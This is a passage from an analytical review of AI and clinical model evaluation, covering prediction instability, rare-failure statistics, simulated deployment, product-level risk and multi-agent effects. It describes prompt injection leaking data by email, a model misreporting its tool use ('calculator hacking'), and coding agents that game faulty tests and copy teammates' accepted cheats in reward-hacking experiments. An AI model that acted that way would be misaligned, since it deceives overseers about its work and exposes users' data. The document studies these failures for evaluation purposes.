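**A patient's risk score can change between training runs while the model's accuracy stays about the same.** In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained each type of model 100 times on simulated patients whose true risks they knew. With 500 training cases, a neural network with two hidden layers was right about 73% of the time, and its accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between runs. But for a patient with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the middle 95% of its estimates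 spanned 49 percentage points on average. The span was 26 points for logistic regression, a simpler method with about the same accuracy. With 5,000 training cases, the spans fell to 15 points for the neural network and 8 for logistic regression.

Those figures come from drawing new training data for each run. When Miller and Blume kept the 500 cases fixed and changed only the random numbers used in training, the network's span was 14 points. They describe the two effects as comparable in size, but 14 points is much less than 49. Still, a 14-point span is large for a patient near a treatment threshold.

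An unstable estimate can still lead to the same decision. Miller and Blume repeated the experiment with data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, using a treatment threshold of about 7%. The estimates varied most among high-risk patients, but many of those patients stayed above the threshold in every run. A hospital whose vendor retrains a model should therefore check both whether overall accuracy has changed and how many patients cross the threshold.

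### Safety scores that leave out the user

Developers often score a chatbot's answer without specifying who asked. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much that matters for advice on health and personal finance. They put general questions, based on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of hypothetical users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a user profile and once with one.

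| User's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | About 5 for finance, 4 for health |
| High | 5 | 3 |

The score of 5 rates the answer for an unspecified person, whom the judge had to imagine, rather than averaging over real users. For highly vulnerable users, the same answer's rating dropped from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", while for the least vulnerable, the blind score was slightly too cautious.

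Users might close the gap by describing their circumstances, so the researchers also added one, three or five personal details to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, but it stayed about a point below the score from a judge without the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the details users said they would share and those professionals considered most relevant, largely because the two lists were similar.

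These results are good evidence that a blind score can hide differences between users, but they only weakly support the estimate that the difference is two points. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI judge against human experts, and a profile full of hardships may lead it to mark down almost any answer. They treat the consistency across three models and two subjects as early evidence that the judge is reliable, but a judge with a steady bias would be just as consistent. The study also used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each theme.

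### Failing subsets behind a good average

A developer who knows which users are vulnerable can test a model's performance for them separately. Finding a failing group that nobody has labelled is harder. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in standard tests of how models perform on data from a new source.

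In these tests, the models that do best on familiar data usually do best on new data too. The researchers trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86.

They then used a program to search the new X-rays for a subset on which that correlation was as low as possible. It found 55,000 images, about 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. On these images, models that had done better on the old data tended to do worse. The overall correlation was still positive because those models tended to do better on the other 23%, by enough to outweigh the difference on the 77%.

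Across seven tests, the largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower) made up between 6% and 75% of the new data. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the hardest images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The researchers think the models had learned shortcuts, such as daylight in wildlife photos, that worked on the old data but failed on part of the new data.

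Because the program was searching for bad subsets, it was likely to find some. As a safeguard, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using one set of models and measured the correlation on others. This shows that the pattern is not peculiar to a few models, but a hospital may still be unable to recognize such patients in advance. For example, conditions of the lining of the lungs were only somewhat more common in one X-ray subset than in the full data (68% against 61%).

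The finding is also easy to exaggerate. The university's news account, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The paper measured a tendency across hundreds or thousands of models, and a correlation of −0.60 does not mean that the top model came last. A model can also rank low on a subset and still be accurate on it. General-purpose models that work with both images and text did not show the reversal on these subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading that as robustness, since those models may have seen the data in training.

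A hospital's own average can hide a group of patients for whom a program works poorly, just as a national average can. Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis program by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those associated with each group's sepsis rate. That is reassuring about those groups, but the check could miss poor performance in a subset of patients that cuts across them.

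### When the average is good enough

Averages often transfer, and some claims transfer better than others. The sepsis program's AUC varied between systems, but version 2 beat version 1 at all four systems and at every threshold. A hospital choosing between the two versions therefore has better evidence than one trying to predict its own AUC. Similarly, a buyer who wants the fewest total errors on new X-rays should usually pick the model that did best on the old ones, given the correlation of 0.86 across all the images.

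Results also transfer better between similar sites. Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large referral centres with complex patients, had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85. Emory and MetroHealth, which also serve broader populations, had 0.90 and 0.92. Wong and colleagues suggest that the program is better at spotting sepsis already present when patients arrive. Consistent with this, 39% and 44% of cases began in the emergency department at Michigan and Oregon, compared with 72% and 60% at Emory and MetroHealth.

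Another referral centre might therefore expect about 0.84 instead of 0.88. The evidence for that adjustment is weak, because the explanation was proposed after the results were known and rests on two systems of each kind. If scores vary equally within each kind, the prediction interval for another referral centre is about 0.68 to 0.92. Without that assumption, the interval must be estimated from the two referral centres alone, and it widens to about 0.32 to 0.98.

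Local testing settles the question more directly, but it takes time and staff. The four systems collected data for two to 17 months, and someone had to work out which patients had sepsis. For chatbots, Kempermann and colleagues concede that testing every combination of user and situation may be impossible, and recommend starting with highly vulnerable users and high-stakes questions.

A hospital can learn a lot from even a modest local test. Suppose it tests the model on 3,000 of its own stays, about 100 of them with sepsis. If the model's AUC is near 0.88, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, a far narrower range than 0.62 to 0.97. A hospital with fewer cases can use shrinkage, which takes a weighted average of its own results and the average across a group of hospitals.

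One can judge whether the test is worth doing from the spread between sites, first by comparing it with the error expected from sampling patients. For the sepsis program, the standard deviation between hospital systems was 0.42 on the logit scale, while the sampling error at each system was about 0.03. Differences that large come from the hospitals and how they use the program, so the average is a weak guide to how it will perform at the next hospital. If the two figures had been about equal, we would have had little evidence that the systems differed.

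The reader can next compare the prediction interval with the threshold for the decision. Suppose a hospital would install the program if its AUC were above 0.80. The interval of 0.62 to 0.97 includes values above and below 0.80, so the hospital should test the program first. If the four AUCs had been 0.87, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.89, the interval would have been about 0.85 to 0.91, and the hospital could reasonably have relied on the other systems' results. Readers can't make either comparison from only a pooled average and its confidence interval, so they should ask for the results from each site.

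Each quantity has to be checked separately. Even if the four systems had nearly the same AUC, a new hospital would still have to set its own threshold, because theirs ranged from 14 to 37.

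## From test queries to use at full scale

A hospital that has tested a program on its own patients knows how often the program fails per case, but it still has to work out what that rate means over years of use. Chatbot developers face the same step on a larger scale, because they test on thousands or millions of queries and their users may send billions. The answer depends on the unit of the claim:

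- A response is one output of the system.
- A query is one input. The same query can get a safe response on one try and a harmful one on the next, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random.
- A user may send hundreds of queries.
- A day is the natural unit for a team that handles incidents as they come in.
- A deployment covers all of its users' queries, often over months or years.

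### What a clean test rules out

Suppose each query in a deployment has probability p of failing, and users send n queries. Then:

Expected number of failures = n × p

Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of failures is correct whether or not the failures are independent, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure requires independence. The two results are nearly equal when n × p is far below 1, and people sometimes treat them as equal even when n × p is not that small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this in a footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. That averages one harmful response a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

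Often a test finds no failures, and p is unknown. The chance of m clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^m. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/m, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So 10,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which would mean up to about 3,000 failures in a deployment of 10 million queries.

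Stronger claims about the same 10 million queries need far more tests.

| Claim | Highest failure rate that fits it | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3,000 failures on average | 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| At most one failure on average | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| A 95% chance of no failures at all | About 1 in 200 million | About 600 million |

Drug researchers call this bound the rule of three. The bound is a ceiling, and the true rate may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that treating the bound as the actual frequency can make a side effect that never appeared in trials look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for such effects. If an AI grader catches only half of all failures, for instance, the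 bound doubles to 6/m.

The bound also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of the queries users will send. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the rule to a random sample of 100,000 public conversations. A behaviour has to occur in about 0.003% of such conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. The calculation gives no bound for conversations unlike those in the sample.

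### When failures cluster

Suppose 100,000 people each send a chatbot 100 queries, and 10,000 of the 10 million queries (0.1%) fail. If the failures are independent, each user has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of seeing at least one, so about 9,500 users are affected. If the failures are concentrated on as few users as possible, 100 people get nothing but failures and the other 99.9% never see one. The company could truthfully report one failure per thousand queries in both cases.

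Days work the same way. Over 100 days, the 10,000 failures could come at about 100 a day, or a faulty update could cause all of them in one day, when a tenth of queries would fail. An incident team sized for the average would cope with the steady trickle but not with the bad day. (Failures can also cluster across operators that share a model, which the next section covers.)

Real failures probably fall between these extremes. Someone who keeps asking about one sensitive subject will encounter failures on that subject more often than someone who uses the chatbot for recipes. A developer making a claim about users should therefore sample users and check all of each user's queries, instead of using the independence formula to convert a per-query rate.

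Clustering also makes a test with no failures weaker evidence. A tester might send 100 prompts 100 times each and see no failures in 10,000 responses. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, this is closer to 100 tests than to 10,000, and up to 3% of prompts could still fail reliably. A deployment of 10 million queries could then produce up to 300,000 failures, compared with 3,000 if all 10,000 responses were independent tests.

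### Asking the same question again

Repeated sampling is still the way to learn how a model responds to a particular query. Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark, without jailbreaks, 10,000 times to five small open models. They also recorded one response per request with the randomness turned off.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
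|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000, not the share of responses that were harmful. This figure is very sensitive to grading errors. If the AI judge wrongly flagged an average of one safe response in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of requests that drew only safe responses as failures. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

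To avoid drawing 10,000 responses every time, they used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A response that the alteration made ten times as likely therefore counted as a tenth of a response. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

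They then had another AI model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A failure rate for "a query" may therefore apply to only one wording of it.

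In a smaller study comparing shallow and deep testing, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and collected either three or 100 responses to each. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with 100 responses. This is almost mathematically certain, because a prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 97% chance of producing no failures in three tries but only a 37% chance in 100. The average failure rate per response doesn't rise with more tries in this way, so the drop in failure-free prompts isn't evidence that three tries understate that rate.

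Broadwater also multiplies failure rates by volume to project incidents per 100,000 responses, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also failing to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

The projection assumes that users send the same mix of queries as the test, but few users send only hazardous prompts. If one real query in 1,000 resembled the test prompts and the rest never failed, the expected count would fall from 5,361 to about five. Broadwater cautions that the projection assumes independent responses, but an expected count doesn't require independence.

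How many responses to collect also depends on the claim. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts, and recommends at least three responses per prompt. That minimum is reasonable for learning how a model usually responds. But a prompt that draws one harmful response in 20 has a safe majority, so a single safe response to it counts as a match.

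### Forecasting failures that the test didn't contain

The zero-failure bound uses only the fact that every test passed, even though some queries came closer to failing than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the queries that came closest to failing to forecast how bad the worst query in a much larger deployment will be. The method has five steps.

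1. For each of m test queries, estimate p, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be above zero even if every response so far was safe.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About i/m of all queries score at least as high as the one ranked i-th.
4. Fit a straight line to those ten points: ln(i/m) = aψ + b.
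5. Extend the line to the point that one query in n reaches, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as the highest flood in a century. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which produces a straight line.

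On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. −ln p then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of a third. Another drop of a third gives a failure probability of 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000, and one more gives 13% for the worst in 100,000. So even if no query in a test failed more than about 1% of the time, we can predict that a larger deployment will contain one that fails about 13% of the time.

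To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. The baseline in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

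| Quantity forecast | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in the whole set | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The predicted probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true one in 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, and in 72% of forecasts across all test sizes. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude seems high if 72% of forecasts were that close. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

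Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is much lower than the probability of getting any harmful answer at all. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error for the worst query was only 0.17, or about 1.5-fold. In the main tests, the forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, so they overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it.

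That last result did not hold up on real users' prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested.

Jones and colleagues trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the riskiest scores keep following a straight line beyond the test. The second is that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about 100. Extending a line fitted to the ordinary prompts' scores would not reveal them. Jones and colleagues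 produced both test and deployment queries with the same generator and, for each topic, the same instructions, which probably made the queries more alike than those of real users.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its worst scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error, by a factor of 60 in a password-guarding game and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with traps.

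Angell and colleagues report reliable forecasts on queries left out of their test, but the check was easy to pass. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% to predict the other 70%. The "deployment" was therefore little more than twice the size of the test and could contain rewordings of the same requests. Jones and colleagues covered a larger increase, but no more than a thousandfold. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use. The forecasts give a developer some warning of those events, but nobody has checked the forecasts at the scale of billions of queries.

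### Finding failures and counting them

In many safety tests, testers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures so they can find and fix the problems. If 20 of 100 hand-picked attacks succeed, the testers have discovered a weakness in the system, but the 20% rate is weak evidence of prevalence, meaning how common failures are among ordinary queries.

OpenAI has published figures that show how much failure rates on test prompts can differ from failure rates in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares rates on the company's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, with rates in ChatGPT after release. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4.

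| Type of disallowed content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The failure rate for graphic violence was about 1,200 times higher on the challenging prompts than in real use. For sexual content it was about 60 times higher, so no single factor converts test rates into real-use rates. The test showed a higher failure rate for graphic violence than for sexual content, although sexual content failures were eight times as common in real use. A perfect score on the crime prompts did not mean that crime-related failures had stopped.

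The last column counts responses, so it doesn't show how many people were affected. If failures were independent, someone who received 1,000 responses would have a 67% chance of getting disallowed sexual content at least once. Most people never ask for it, so the real share of users who get it is probably much lower.

Williams and colleagues wanted to predict more accurately, before release, how often a new model would fail in use. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last response, had the new model write a replacement, and used an AI grader to count failures. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Thirteen disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the challenging prompts correctly predicted 7.

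OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the predicted rates. Some errors were much larger. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but the real rate was 35.2. Over 10 million responses, that would mean 3,520 cases instead of the predicted 170. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

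A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model, did about as well on average as the simulation, which came closer in 11 of 20 categories. The simulation did better where rates changed a lot, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories, but a developer can't know beforehand which categories those will be. The researchers also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after its release, though before looking at the real rates.

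The real rates cover only part of OpenAI's business, because the study left out corporate accounts, the coding product, other companies' software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. Rates also changed within a single release, typically by more from week to week than from one model to the next, so even a correct average can be wrong for a particular week.

Outsiders without access to private conversations can replay public ones instead. Sheahan and Carroll, who also work at OpenAI, did this with WildChat and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the categories most relevant to AI agents, such as lying about tool use, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short, simple chats.

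Simulation is a poor way to discover very rare failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of turning up in a million simulated conversations, yet it would occur about 100 times in a billion real ones. Developers still need hand-picked attacks to find such failures, and if one is dangerous enough, they should fix it without waiting to learn how common it is.

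## From a model to a product and to many interacting agents

OpenAI's forecasts showed that even realistic test queries can give misleading results if the software around the model differs from that in the real product. The problem grows when several AI agents work together, because a failure can spread between them, or when several companies rely on one model, because the same person can be affected by a failure at every one of them.

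### Whether safety belongs to the model

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI safety is not a model property* in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone, because safety depends on the setting in which people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

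They add that a provider can spot misuse more easily by reviewing whole accounts than by judging single queries. One request for an email about a deadline reveals almost nothing, but 300 such requests from one account, each for an email to a different employee of the same bank, look suspicious.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI policy, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepted several of their points but objected to blanket statements. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes careful judgement.

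Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than the titles suggest. They were writing mainly about misuse, thought their argument was weaker for problems such as bias and accidents, and did not call safety training useless. Much of their case is about what a test of a model can establish, while O'Keefe's is about where to intervene. Both can be right, because training a model to refuse some requests can prevent harm even if its refusal rate is a poor guide to how much harm people will do with it.

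A correction to the essay supports O'Keefe. Narayanan and Kapoor had first listed sexual images made without a person's consent as an exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented, so it can only refuse all nude images or none. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but added that refusing all of them is an acceptable tradeoff, whereas refusing all emails is not. Whether a safeguard belongs in the model therefore depends partly on what else it would block.

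A result about a model is sometimes enough, as in Palia and colleagues' example of a model that provides workable help with building a chemical weapon. One verified answer may be enough to justify restricting access or fixing the model, and a failure rate would add little. A hundred refusals would be less conclusive, since a reworded request might still succeed. The evidence and the claim are both about what the model can do, so they have the same unit of analysis. The answer does not show that every product built on the model would give the same help, since a filter might block it. It also does not show how likely an attack is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone planning a biological attack would also need materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the pathogen.

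With phishing, by contrast, even if a model writes a persuasive email in all 100 tests, whether its release will lead to more successful phishing still depends on how well scanners catch malicious links and how persuasive criminals' emails already were. Refusals in all 100 tests would not settle the matter either, because a criminal could ask for the same email without mentioning phishing.

### What a product adds

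A product can inherit risks from its model and create new ones. Palia and colleagues describe a security assistant that accurately summarizes the scans it ran but never scanned the most important machines. A test of how well the model summarizes would not detect that failure.

Each part of a product can move the risk in either direction, as these illustrations show.

| Part | How it can raise the risk | How it can lower the risk |
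|---|---|---|
| Tools | A wrong answer becomes a wrong action, such as a refund to the wrong customer. | A calculator replaces the model's mental arithmetic. |
| Permissions | An assistant that can send email can leak what it reads. | With read-only access, a bad command changes nothing. |
| Retrieval | A document contains false or malicious text. | The model sees the current drug label and doesn't rely on memory. |
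| Safeguards | Staff trust a filter and stop checking answers themselves. | The filter blocks a harmful answer. |
| Users | A beginner acts on a mistake, or an attacker keeps trying. | A pharmacist notices a wrong dose. |

Suppose a model obeys 2% of the prompt injections in a test. (A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a document or web page for the model to read.) Three products use this model:

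- A poetry program reads only what its user types, so hidden instructions in outside documents never reach it.
- An email summarizer reads outside messages but can't send anything. An attacker could distort a summary but could not use the program to email out private data.
- An office assistant reads 1,000 outside documents a day, of which 1% contain an injection, and it can send email. It would obey 1,000 × 1% × 2% = 0.2 injections a day, or one every five days.

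If a person had to approve every email from the office assistant and caught nine in ten of the bad ones, a bad email would get through about once every 50 days. The model's 2% figure is the same in all these cases, but the danger ranges from none to a regular leak.

### Carrying evidence over to a product

Palia and colleagues use the term "evidence transfer" for the argument that a result from one configuration still applies to another. For the office assistant, someone relying on the 2% figure would need to work out four things.

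1. Matched parts. The product uses the same version of the model as the test, with the same settings.
2. Changed parts. The test used short documents and a simulated mailbox, while the product reads long company files and sends real email.
3. Mechanisms affected. Long files might change how often the model obeys an injection, so they could make the 2% itself wrong. Permission to send email changes what happens after the model obeys. The number of outside documents changes how many injections reach the model.
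4. Triggers for retesting. These would include a new model version, a new data source, a new permission, or a decision to drop the human approval step.

The third step is the most important because it identifies which differences matter. In this example, the 2% has to be measured again because the files are long, while the number of documents only requires a new multiplication.

Palia and colleagues also want evaluators to report three findings separately: whether the product inherits the model's weakness, whether its safeguards work, and whether the old measurement still applies. The office assistant clearly inherits the weakness, and its approval step might work well, but neither would show that 2% is the right rate for long files. Without a convincing argument that it is, the evaluator can retest the changed parts or limit the claim to the tested configuration.

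### One model through two routes

Evaluators usually reach a model through its API (application programming interface), a connection for software, while most of the public uses a chat website. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters. The study put 401 multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through both routes, with web search on and off, and asked each question three times under each condition, for a total of 4,812 responses. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several kinds of safety problem.

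| Benchmark | Web search | Correct through the API | Correct on the chat website |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

An evaluator who used the API without search would report an error rate of 11.5% on SafetyBench, while one who used the website with search would report 15.6%, about a third higher. Search also changed which route had the higher error rate on that benchmark, so an evaluator could not correct for the route by subtracting a fixed number of points.

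Part of the difference between API and website answers is ordinary randomness. On SafetyBench without search, an API answer and a website answer to the same question differed 10.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for two website answers and 4.3% for two API answers. The route has an effect beyond chance, but asking the website twice produces nearly as much disagreement as comparing the website with the API.

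The paper exaggerates one result. Encarnación and colleagues write that website responses were "roughly half as likely" to be correct as API responses on SafetyBench without search, although the website was correct 85.9% of the time and the API 88.5%. The "half" comes from an odds ratio of 0.53. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so halving them lowers a high probability by much less than half. This odds ratio also compares the website and the API on a given question, and their overall accuracies differ less because the model gets many questions right, or wrong, on both.

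They also warn that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. The worry is reasonable, but their evidence is thin. The model refused only six times, on four questions about bias, none of which asked for dangerous help.

The study covers one model, and the researchers did not log in to the website, so its percentages may not apply to other products or to users with saved preferences. It does show that the route and the search setting belong on the list of changed parts.

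### Instructions that help one model and not another

A product's safeguards often include scaffolding, the instructions and software that guide a model through a task. The 180-transcript experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues tested whether the same scaffolding works on different models. It compared a plain chatbot with three set-ups. One made the model ask clarifying questions first, another made it propose a plan and wait for approval, and the third told it to help the user check its answer. Two coders who didn't know which set-up had produced each transcript scored how well the model helped the user check the answer, from 0 to 2.

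The last set-up raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in all four set-ups, though it had plenty of room to improve. Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot.

In the notation used earlier, deployed behaviour is B = f(M, S, C). Scaffolding adds about 1.6 points to Claude's score and nothing to GPT-4o's, so f is not a sum, m + s + c, and a developer cannot measure s once and add it to any model's score. An operator who replaces the model therefore has to test the safeguards again.

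The experiment is too small to rank models, with 15 transcripts for each combination of model and set-up. The successful set-up also included an instruction to do what the coders were scoring, so Claude's result mostly shows that it followed that instruction.

Testing every combination of model and set-up would be expensive, and results from differently built products are hard to compare. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest running all models inside the same few set-ups. That would make comparisons fairer, but an operator with a different set-up would still need to run a local test.

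### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing one agent at a time can miss what happens when agents read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines this in 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent either failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test required. In teams, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, software labelled an entry "accepted" if it passed the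 visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after an accepted cheat appeared in their record, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

Those last two figures probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. They compare agents according to what their teammates happened to do, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may well lead its teammates to cheat too. A later experiment avoided this by planting a fixed number of accepted cheats in the record.

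| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large. But gpt-5.6-luna, the model in the first 14 experiments, started from 44% here and not from 4%.

The wording of the instructions can explain a high starting rate of cheating. In the first team experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The original comparison between lone agents and teams had therefore varied both the team setting and the sentence, and the sentence accounted for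 the difference in the first round.

We can use the figures for gpt-4.1 to see how contagion changes a forecast. Suppose 16 copies work as a team and each has a 9% chance of cheating in the first round. We would expect 1.4 cheaters, with a 78% chance of at least one. If every agent then sees an accepted cheat and 86% copy it, the expected number in the second round is about 14, rather than the 1.4 we would get by multiplying the single-agent rate by 16.

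Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team chat about a cheat with no label, 20% of agents cheated. With the same warning, 82% cheated when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

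Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on their next problem, even when the record for that problem was empty (70%, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty). The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which suggests that starting a new session reduces this effect.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. How far a cheat spreads across the whole network depends heavily on the task. On the first of two problems, the share of all agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the second, nobody cheated in any of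 3,055 submissions.

The study's total of 20,111 agents makes the network evidence look broader than it is. The study counts each agent once per round, so the 9,167 "agents" in the networks were 2,292 agents over four rounds. The sample for a claim about how networks behave is 12 networks and two problems.

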